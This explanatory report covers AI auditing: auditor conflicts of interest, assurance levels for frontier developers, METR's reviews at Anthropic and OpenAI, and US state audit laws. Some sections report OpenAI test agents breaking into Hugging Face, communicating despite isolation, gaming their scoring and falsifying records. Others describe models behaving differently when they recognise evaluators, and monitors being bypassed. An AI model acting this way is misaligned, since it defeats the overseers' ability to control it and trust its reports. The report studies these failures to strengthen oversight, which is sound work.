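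Auditors had little power over the companies they examined. Eighty percent had recommended changes that companies did not make. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 65% lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, so an outsider would have struggled to tell a strict audit from a lenient one.

Most auditors also kept their work private. When researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and only four supplied any results. Yet the auditors whom respondents named as the best in the field tended to be people who published. Reputation may therefore reward openness, although many of the respondents were researchers and campaigners, who rarely hire auditors.

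Ninety-five percent of respondents wanted the law to require audits of at least some AI systems, but formal accreditation of auditors and certification of AI systems were among the three least popular of 13 proposals for regulation.

No survey of similar size seems to have followed. The ten experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) said people still judge evaluators mainly by informal impressions of their work and reputation. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits that examine a whole AI system and its risks. Most of these audits lacked independent auditors and did not systematically follow a standard, and over 66% were only concepts or proposals. Neither study tests whether fees make AI auditors lenient, and AI auditing still has no equivalent of Gujarat's repeat checks.

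### What each remedy fixes and costs

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company cannot shop for a lenient auditor | Auditors must learn about an unfamiliar company, and AI has few to choose from |
| Pooled payment | The fee no longer comes from the company | Someone must set the fee and run the fund |
| Rotation | The auditor and client have less time to become close | Each new auditor starts from scratch and still needs future clients |
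| Cooling-off periods | Auditors have less reason to please a company in the hope of a job there | The pool of experts shrinks |
| Disclosure | Readers can allow for a conflict of interest | The conflict remains |
| Liability | Negligence becomes more expensive | Cases take years, and auditors may avoid risky systems |
| A supervisor of auditors | A bad audit is more likely to come to light | The supervisor needs legal powers, expert staff and independence from the industry |

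Some of these remedies do little on their own. Duflo and colleagues note that if money comes from a central fund but companies still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency will still attract business. If someone else assigns the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the work, the auditor will cut corners. Higher pay without repeat checks could raise auditors' incomes without improving their reports. Rotation looks especially weak, because Gujarat already required it every three years when its auditors were inventing readings.

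Cooling-off periods are awkward in AI because many experts have recently worked for the companies they would audit, or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit. Recent employees could still help with narrow technical tasks, and everyone involved would disclose their holdings. This seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the lead auditor does more than sign off on the former employees' work.

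Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client for too much of their income. Other professions often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of yearly fees. An auditor that specialises in the most capable AI models has so few potential clients that it could easily exceed either limit, so they suggest that AI may need a higher one.

US public companies still pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors now have a supervisor. After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also argued that companies should be required to change auditors periodically, but Congress left this out of the act.

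Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, which might have a second auditor redo some audits with the same access as the first. A government would have to approve the board's standards, though several governments could share the power to appoint and remove its members. Many members would come from outside both AI and auditing. In Merrow's case, the board would raise the chance of discovery. Leniency becomes unprofitable once that chance exceeds 4%, so the board would not need to recheck every audit. But it would need people who could recognise a bad audit, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit that can pay more than the government does.

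In an appendix, they list other ways to fund audits: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, an industry levy, or some combination. They find little evidence on how well these work, recommend none of them yet, and call for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

Insurers have reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares only about losses it has agreed to cover. If its policy excludes discrimination claims, or if Merrow's rejected applicants never learn why they were rejected, the insurer has no reason to pay for an audit of Merrow's impact ratio. Insurers also have no reason to pay for audits of harms too large or uncertain to insure. Brundage and colleagues themselves expect insurance to work better for the everyday use of AI than for the development of the most advanced models.

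Customers' interests may also differ from the public's. The supermarket wants to know whether Merrow's software identifies good cashiers, but may prefer not to have written evidence that the software disadvantages women. A levy avoids this problem because the auditor's pay does not depend on any one buyer. The levy should not go to a body that the AI companies control, since that body could favour lenient auditors on behalf of the whole industry.

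For hiring tools and similar systems, the strongest option is probably to fund audits through a levy on vendors and have a regulator assign the auditors and repeat some of their calculations. The most capable AI models have too few auditors to assign them by frequent lotteries, so a sensible first step would be to let the company propose an auditor but require a regulator's consent to appoint or dismiss it. ISO/IEC 42006 and California's planned registry of auditors cover auditors' fitness to audit, but a qualified auditor can still lose a client by being strict.

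### Testing the charge of "audit washing"

Audit washing means using a weak audit to make a company or product look more trustworthy than the evidence justifies. The charge applies only if the audit establishes less than people are led to believe and someone benefits from the misunderstanding, so a poor audit that nobody advertises doesn't qualify.

HireVue's use of its ORCAA audit, as critics described it, is a good example. Another is the New York vendor's claim that its screening was unbiased, which readers could not check against its published audit.

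Facebook's assessments fit less well, because the regulator, the FTC, did much of the overselling. Gray quotes its then head of consumer protection as saying that auditors would make sure Google and Facebook were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". The Google assessments covered seven vague points, such as whether the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. Gray suggests that people may share more personal information online if they believe the FTC is guarding it.

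More than four in five audit reports on Europe's large platforms were negative overall, so calling AI auditing in general a public relations exercise goes too far. The auditors may still have helped the platforms by declining to judge the most serious risks, though they openly said they had declined. Researchers also know little about whether audits change how much the public trusts an AI system.

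The people interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* disagreed about whether a legal definition of an audit would prevent washing. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit company Parity, feared that a vague legal requirement would attract "disingenuous businesses" offering to satisfy it. Cathy O'Neil, head of the consultancy ORCAA, feared that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly. Among survey respondents, 47% favoured an explicit definition and 53% preferred standards and guidelines. Both sides have since found some support in New York City, which defined a bias audit as little more than a set of ratios, and where some auditors still calculated those ratios from data that could not reveal bias.

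## How deeply can outsiders audit a frontier AI developer?

Even an auditor with no reason to be lenient can report only on what the company allows it to examine. At frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, outsiders have mostly tested individual models or reviewed individual documents, usually for a few weeks at most. They have found real errors. But no outsider can yet confirm what a developer does with all of its models and computers, and some of the technology needed to do so is unproven.

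### Why testing the released model is not enough

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main model involved was an internal one, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. An auditor who had tested only OpenAI's public products would not have examined that model.

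An auditor can be right about the part of a company it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". A developer runs many models at once, including unfinished versions, versions adapted for a single customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The public product may be the safest of them. Even a single model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another, because its behaviour depends on the instructions, filters and tools around it. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when it works as an agent over many steps.

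A company can also protect its public service well while leaving its training servers exposed. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model without the company's safeguards. Thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier developers.

### What an audit of the whole company would cover

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk:

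- **Misuse**, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks or fraud.
- **Unintended behaviour**, such as an agent permanently deleting important files.
- **Information security**, including theft of models or user data and sabotage of the models themselves.
- **Social harms** that arise as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

In each category, the auditor would check whether the company's statements are true and whether the company follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

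Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the latest 300 entries in the public AI Incident Database. The categories covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very significant harm. This is only modest support for the categories, because a public database will miss incidents that companies kept to themselves. The proposal also leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

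Auditors would look at computing hardware and management as well as models. Records of chip use can reveal a large training run that the company did not mention. Knowing who writes the safety documents and what pressures they face also helps auditors judge how far to trust those documents.

The proposal covers developers who keep their model weights private and whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Many of its 48 listed authors, including three at METR, work for organisations that assess AI systems, so their employers could benefit from a larger market for audits. But they openly acknowledge how little today's audits can establish.

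### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors in other industries distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance so that readers know how much confidence to place in a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for the same purpose. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor still assumes | Estimated cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
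|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; written statements; some internal information | The company's statements are mostly true | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; samples of training and computing records; internal safety documents; interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
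| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | The monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections of buildings and chips at short notice; several independent teams | Nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

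Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice but concede that some other professions would not count it as an audit. They recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and their dates for reaching those two levels depend on large investments starting soon.

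Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that the estimates are too low. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI services there in six days, as much as the estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit.

### What an auditor could conclude about one claim

Larkfield, an invented AI developer, says, "We use our strongest model internally only under monitoring." An auditor would first have to make this claim precise. "Monitoring" could mean that software records each session, or that a person reads the alerts and can stop the model. "Our strongest model" could exclude a stronger version still in training. Suppose Larkfield agrees that the claim covers every version that staff or automated programs can run, and that monitoring means software checks each session and a person reviews every alert within an hour.

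In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor reads a description of the monitoring system, interviews the managers responsible for it and receives a signed statement that the system covers every session. The auditor can also query the model, but this shows what the model can do and reveals little about how Larkfield's staff use it. The auditor could fairly conclude, "In three weeks, we found nothing that contradicted the company's description of how it monitors this model." If an engineer had set up a way to run the model without the monitor, the auditor would probably not find out.

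At AAL-2 the auditor can check records. Suppose the auditor picks 300 sessions at random from Larkfield's list and finds a monitoring record for every one. If 1% of the listed sessions had been unmonitored, a sample of 300 would have included at least one of them about 95% of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true share is below 1%. But if Larkfield runs 2 million sessions a year, a share just below 1% would still mean nearly 20,000 unmonitored sessions. Larkfield also supplies the list, which could leave out exactly the sessions that bypassed the monitor. Interviews with engineers might reveal such a gap if the engineers know about it and feel free to mention it.

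An AAL-3 auditor would compare the list with the hardware. If Larkfield's chips could have supplied 100 million hours of computing in a year and its records account for 97 million, the auditor would ask what happened to the other 3 million. The chips may have been idle or under repair. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting. It would catch a large secret training run much more easily than a few unmonitored sessions, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. If the measuring tools worked, the auditor could conclude that Larkfield had made no major unmonitored use of the model.

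An AAL-4 auditor would assume that Larkfield is trying to cheat. Several teams would test whether the chips report their activity truthfully, visit data centres without warning and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They might conclude that Larkfield could not have hidden significant unmonitored use. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this much certainty to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

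Even then, the claim could be true and the monitoring useless, because software that checked every session but never flagged a problem would satisfy Larkfield's definition. The auditor should therefore also test whether the monitor raises alerts when it should. A company can also be honest with its auditor but wrong about its own models. OpenAI, for example, was not aware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

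### Deep access and trade secrets

An auditor who can only query a model may prove that it can do something dangerous, but will struggle to prove that it cannot, because better questions might have drawn out the ability. Auditors therefore also want to test versions without safeguards, to estimate how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. With access to the weights, they can retrain the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, or look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. They can use training records to check whether the company trained the model on the test questions, and decision logs to check whether managers followed the company's own release rules.

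Auditors also need to talk to staff, whose work may differ from the written policy. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, since a stolen model could be very valuable to a competitor or help a hostile government. Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards that other industries already use. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on laptops the company monitors, under confidentiality agreements with penalties for breaches. The company can also limit its most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, as companies do when they examine each other's books before a merger.

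Secure hardware might one day let an auditor test a developer's model without the auditor seeing the model or the developer seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems outside normal use.

When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do. This rule would be useful because a company could otherwise improve its result by withholding its worst records.

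Publishing an audit report raises the same conflict between scrutiny and secrecy. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko reports that at Anthropic they would see about as much as the internal risk teams do, and could publish what they found. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Some redaction is justified, since a report that described an unrepaired security hole would help attackers, so Chiodo goes too far in saying that a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". But the law professor Lilian Edwards expects commercial and political interests to influence what companies remove, and outsiders cannot check a passage they never see. Brundage and colleagues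 would give the unredacted report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, who could object if the public version was misleading.

Auditors who spend a long time inside a company may also become less willing to criticise it. Edwards calls Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo expects evaluators who go to staff drinks every Friday to find criticism harder. An AAL-3 audit would last for years, which would help its auditors understand the company better but could create the same problem. Brundage and colleagues therefore want several auditors at that level and a separate body that can inspect their work.

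### Why a finding expires

Suppose an auditor confirms Larkfield's claim in March. In April, Larkfield gives the model access to the internet, and in May it switches to a cheaper monitor that misses more. The March finding no longer describes Larkfield's safeguards, although the model is the same.

Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people use the system. If one of these changes significantly, the finding should lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance until someone rechecks it. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model, a large training run or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the system's behavior for changes.

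The difficult part is deciding which changes to a system are significant enough to invalidate an audit finding. If every small update did, companies would seldom have a valid finding, but a series of small updates can add up to a very different system. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it matters, but Brundage and colleagues note that AI auditors have not agreed on anything similar.

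METR already limits its conclusions to particular versions of a document. It separately reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from the model Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February 2026 and one METR received on 3 March. METR (2026) promised a further review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. Limiting a review to one version prevents a company from revising a document after a favourable review and keeping the endorsement, but readers still cannot tell when a change to the model has made the review obsolete.

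### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR had access to some confidential material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

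METR then examined part of a broader Anthropic risk report from February 2026. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included an internal survey on how people used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were not detailed enough, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

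METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It eventually agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. The tests are more persuasive than the lack of reports, which is weak evidence because a company that had automated its own research might not announce it.

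This review shows that outsiders can catch a bad argument with fairly modest access. An auditor who could only pass or fail the conclusion would have passed it, and readers would not have learned how poor the supporting evidence was. But METR reviewed only Anthropic's reasoning about one type of risk, so readers could not infer from the review that Anthropic's security was good or that a more capable model would be safe.

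### What METR could see at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR accepted no fee, only the free AI services it needed for the analysis.

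The team found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit. METR pointed out gaps in the data in its first drafts, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more data. The first records covered about 285 agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end, METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on their main message board. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the published terms did not oblige it to extend the visit, and a less cooperative company could have stopped after two days.

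The agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. METR did not investigate:

- how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

The investigation covered only the period up to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its own systems after then. METR also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, including, it said, for its own researchers. The team could therefore read what the model had done but not test how it would have behaved under different conditions.

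OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR says that, apart from places marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. This confirms that an unpaid investigator can still have a reason to be gentle if future access depends on the company.

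The records were less reliable than company records usually are. METR found that AI agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of them. The falsifications it found were obvious experiments. METR considered successful large-scale tampering unlikely but could not rule it out. The four assurance levels mainly describe how hard it would be for a company to deceive its auditor, but here the company was cooperating and some of the false evidence came from its AI.

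METR also had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, estimates that the model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. METR checked samples of the model's work by hand and found errors, and it expects that others remain. Using another company's model for part of the analysis would have been a sensible precaution, because any disagreement between the two models about an agent's behaviour would have shown the investigators which records to read themselves.

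Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the value of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One argued that the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI controlled METR's access and could redact the text. Another replied that it was much better than having only OpenAI's account. The second reader has the stronger case, since METR published details that OpenAI might not have volunteered and told readers exactly what it had not examined. The investigation explains how the agents behaved and why, but it cannot establish that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

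METR's work at both companies depended on an invitation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. This is slightly exaggerated, because government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed, though those tests were also voluntary.

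### Can auditors keep up?

Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and that no standard defines a rigorous audit. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors should follow a common process but remain free to choose their methods and widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. This approach works well for questions about the company, such as whether Larkfield's managers approved a release or whether monitoring records exist, because answering them requires no new science. It works less well for questions about what a new model can do, because outdated tests may be too weak to detect its capabilities.

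Models may also behave differently when they recognise an auditor. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce reported giving models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to detect.

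Chiodo would address this by examining samples of a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past use do not help anticipate new problems. An auditor could use samples of real work to learn what the model has done and tests to explore what it might do. If the model behaved worse in real work than in tests, that would be an important finding. Steinhardt says the field does not know how to solve the problem, so for now auditors should put more weight on safeguards that do not depend on the model's good behaviour, such as limits on which computers it can reach.

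The shortage of auditors may worsen as demand grows. California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which few organisations could supply. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists from other organisations. A large accounting firm, for example, could work with a small group that knows how to test models for biological risks. The lead auditor would remain responsible for the whole audit.

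A rough calculation suggests that the shortage limits how many companies auditors can examine closely, but that they could still examine a few. Suppose an AAL-2 audit takes 20 people six months, or ten person-years. Auditing the five most advanced developers every year would then occupy 50 people full-time, a large but feasible share of the few hundred who now do such work. Auditing 30 developers this way would take 300 people and could occupy all of them.

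## Which US rules now call for outside auditors, and what must the auditors check?

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier AI developers to hire outside auditors, and the requirement begins in 2028. California has written rules for auditors without requiring any developer to hire one, and Virginia has ordered a study. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. None of the three states has set a limit on how dangerous a model may be, so auditors will mostly check whether companies follow their own written policies.

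### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for large AI developers, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither requires an audit. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The audit clause in the Illinois law resembles the one in SB 1047.

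The audit duty covers a developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The developer and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Merrow's hiring software is far below the first threshold. A start-up that met the first threshold but not the second would have to publish basic information about its model but would not need an audit.

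The Act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Larkfield, the invented AI developer, could therefore receive a clean audit report even if its chatbot encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

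From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it measures catastrophic risk, when it applies safeguards, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. Covering internal models is valuable because the Hugging Face break-in involved one. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish its reasons within 30 days. Before it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The auditor checks compliance with all of these duties.

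The audit can leave out two important duties because it has to cover only the Act's section on frameworks. Other sections require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and forbid them from retaliating against whistleblowers. An auditor could approve Larkfield's plan for responding to incidents without checking whether Larkfield had reported any.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", have demonstrated competence, and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. No official has to approve the auditor, and a developer can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, as Gujarat's factories could before the experiment there.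 The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Illinois clause mentions only materials, while Europe's rules for online platforms expressly give auditors access to staff, premises and test environments. A cooperative company would probably allow staff interviews and model tests, but an uncooperative one could argue that the Illinois law does not require them.

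In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess internal controls in detail, and disclose the methods used and any conflicts of interest. The Act does not define substantial compliance. It also does not set a level of assurance, so a check lasting a few weeks, like AAL-1, might satisfy it as well as a much deeper one.

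Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must normally describe and justify what it removed. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get a redacted copy. The audit clause gives them no right to the full report. Brundage and colleagues would let regulators see the full report in some cases.

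Only the attorney general can sue for violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company risks a penalty if it skips the audit, fails to publish the required documents or breaks its own framework, but a negative audit opinion is not a violation. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue, and an AAL-2 audit would probably cost at least that much. A developer therefore has little financial reason to buy a thorough audit just to avoid a first fine, though it may care more about the publicity.

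Unlike New York City, Illinois should know which companies its law covers. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. The state will publish a list of those that have filed. Few companies can afford to train models large enough to fall under the law, so officials should easily notice any that are missing.

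### What an Illinois auditor can measure against today

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as part of a shift from companies' own disclosures to independent verification. The auditor will verify many of those disclosures, but the company still writes most of the criteria.

Suppose Larkfield's framework requires extra safeguards if a model can break into at least eight of ten test networks without human help. Its new model breaks into seven, so Larkfield releases it without the extra safeguards. The auditor can confirm the score, check that Larkfield ran the test before release, and read the record of who approved the decision. If all of that is in order, Larkfield has followed its framework. The auditor may find seven out of ten alarming, but the Act doesn't limit how high Larkfield can set its threshold.

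If Larkfield had set the threshold at five, the same release would have broken its framework and exposed it to a penalty, so the law gives companies a reason to make modest or vague promises. Publication partly offsets this, because outsiders can compare Larkfield's threshold with other companies' and read its justification for any change. Platforms under Europe's Digital Services Act have a similar incentive.

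Checking compliance with the ban on misleading statements comes much closer to judging the model's safety than checking signatures does. Suppose Larkfield announces that its model "poses no serious risk of cyberattack". The auditor could ask whether staff knew about the seven successful break-ins, whether the test had been too easy, and whether any internal document contradicted the announcement. But Larkfield could still defend the statement as reasonable and made in good faith, and two competent auditors might disagree about whether it was.

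The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but the Act does not name any that the company must adopt. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, the only generally recognised framework of its kind. The coalition is a campaign group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills. Its claim overlooks ISO/IEC 42001. Both documents mainly help a company organise how it handles risk, so an auditor could not use either to decide whether Larkfield's threshold should be five or eight.

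Auditors can also borrow from accountancy, which has established rules on collecting evidence, taking samples and documenting conclusions. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" is therefore meaningful for checking whether Larkfield followed its procedures, but financial auditors have no equivalent tradition for deciding whether a test of hacking ability was hard enough.

The first audits may also be thin, because the duty to have a framework and the duty to hire an auditor start on the same day. An auditor who began work in January 2028 would find almost no record of compliance with the Illinois law. Auditors could prepare by reading the similar frameworks that California already requires large developers to publish. It would still make sense to do the first audit late in 2028, when there are several months of decisions to sample. The Act requires companies to hire an auditor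 every year but sets no deadline for the auditor's report.

### California: rules for auditors nobody has to hire

Newsom signed two auditing bills together in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 concerns the best-qualified auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. Neither bill requires an AI developer to get an audit.

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors the state designates as experts in assessing AI risk. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, can manage conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A designated organisation may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency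 must also create procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation, for example for false statements in an audit report or weak cybersecurity.

The law's working groups only advise the agency, which makes the decisions, although the Transparency Coalition describes the groups as setting the standards for these organisations. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency must report their findings to the legislature. The agency mainly decides who is fit to assess AI systems, rather than how safe a system must be. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two designated organisations could test the same model differently and reach opposite conclusions.

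Earlier drafts were more ambitious. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes one that would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. If a state-approved private body had certified the model, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. According to a California State Assembly analysis, these would have included minimum standards for complying with the law and "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceeded it.

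Legislators dropped both ideas. They were right to drop the presumption, since it would have given certificates legal weight before anyone knew how reliable they were. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit, but the audit is not conclusive. Losing the commission was a greater loss, because its standards might have given auditors in other states, including Illinois, a better benchmark than a developer's own framework.

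AB 1405 applies to more auditors but requires less of them. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term covers audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. A purely voluntary test of whether a model can design a weapon seems to fall outside it.

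To register, auditors must pay a fee, list their qualifications, and explain which standards they use and why they consider their methods accurate. The law does not require the agency to examine auditors' competence before registering them, and the state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Companies may still advertise that they used a "state-registered auditor", and customers may mistake this for official approval.

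The rules on independence are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, and they may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and was materially involved in the subject of the audit while employed there. They may not negotiate a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final version lets them apply as soon as the audit ends.

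AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. Readers can then distinguish a clean result from an incomplete check. But the auditor has to give the report only to the audited company, and the law does not require the company to publish it. The law also gives auditors no right of access, so they can record that a company refused to show them something but cannot make the company show it.

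AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can refer it to the attorney general or, after a warning and a chance to correct the problem, remove it from the registry. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's own rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This avoids duplicate rules for the big accounting firms, but their regulator may know little about AI.

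### Virginia: a study instead of a licence

The original version of Virginia's HB 797 would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence to verify AI systems (VPAP, 2026). The trade group Chamber of Progress opposed it as a "broad, mandatory" regime without clear evidence that it would make the public safer. The lack of evidence was a fair concern, but "mandatory" is harder to justify, because the bill as VPAP summarises it did not require AI companies to hire a licensed auditor.

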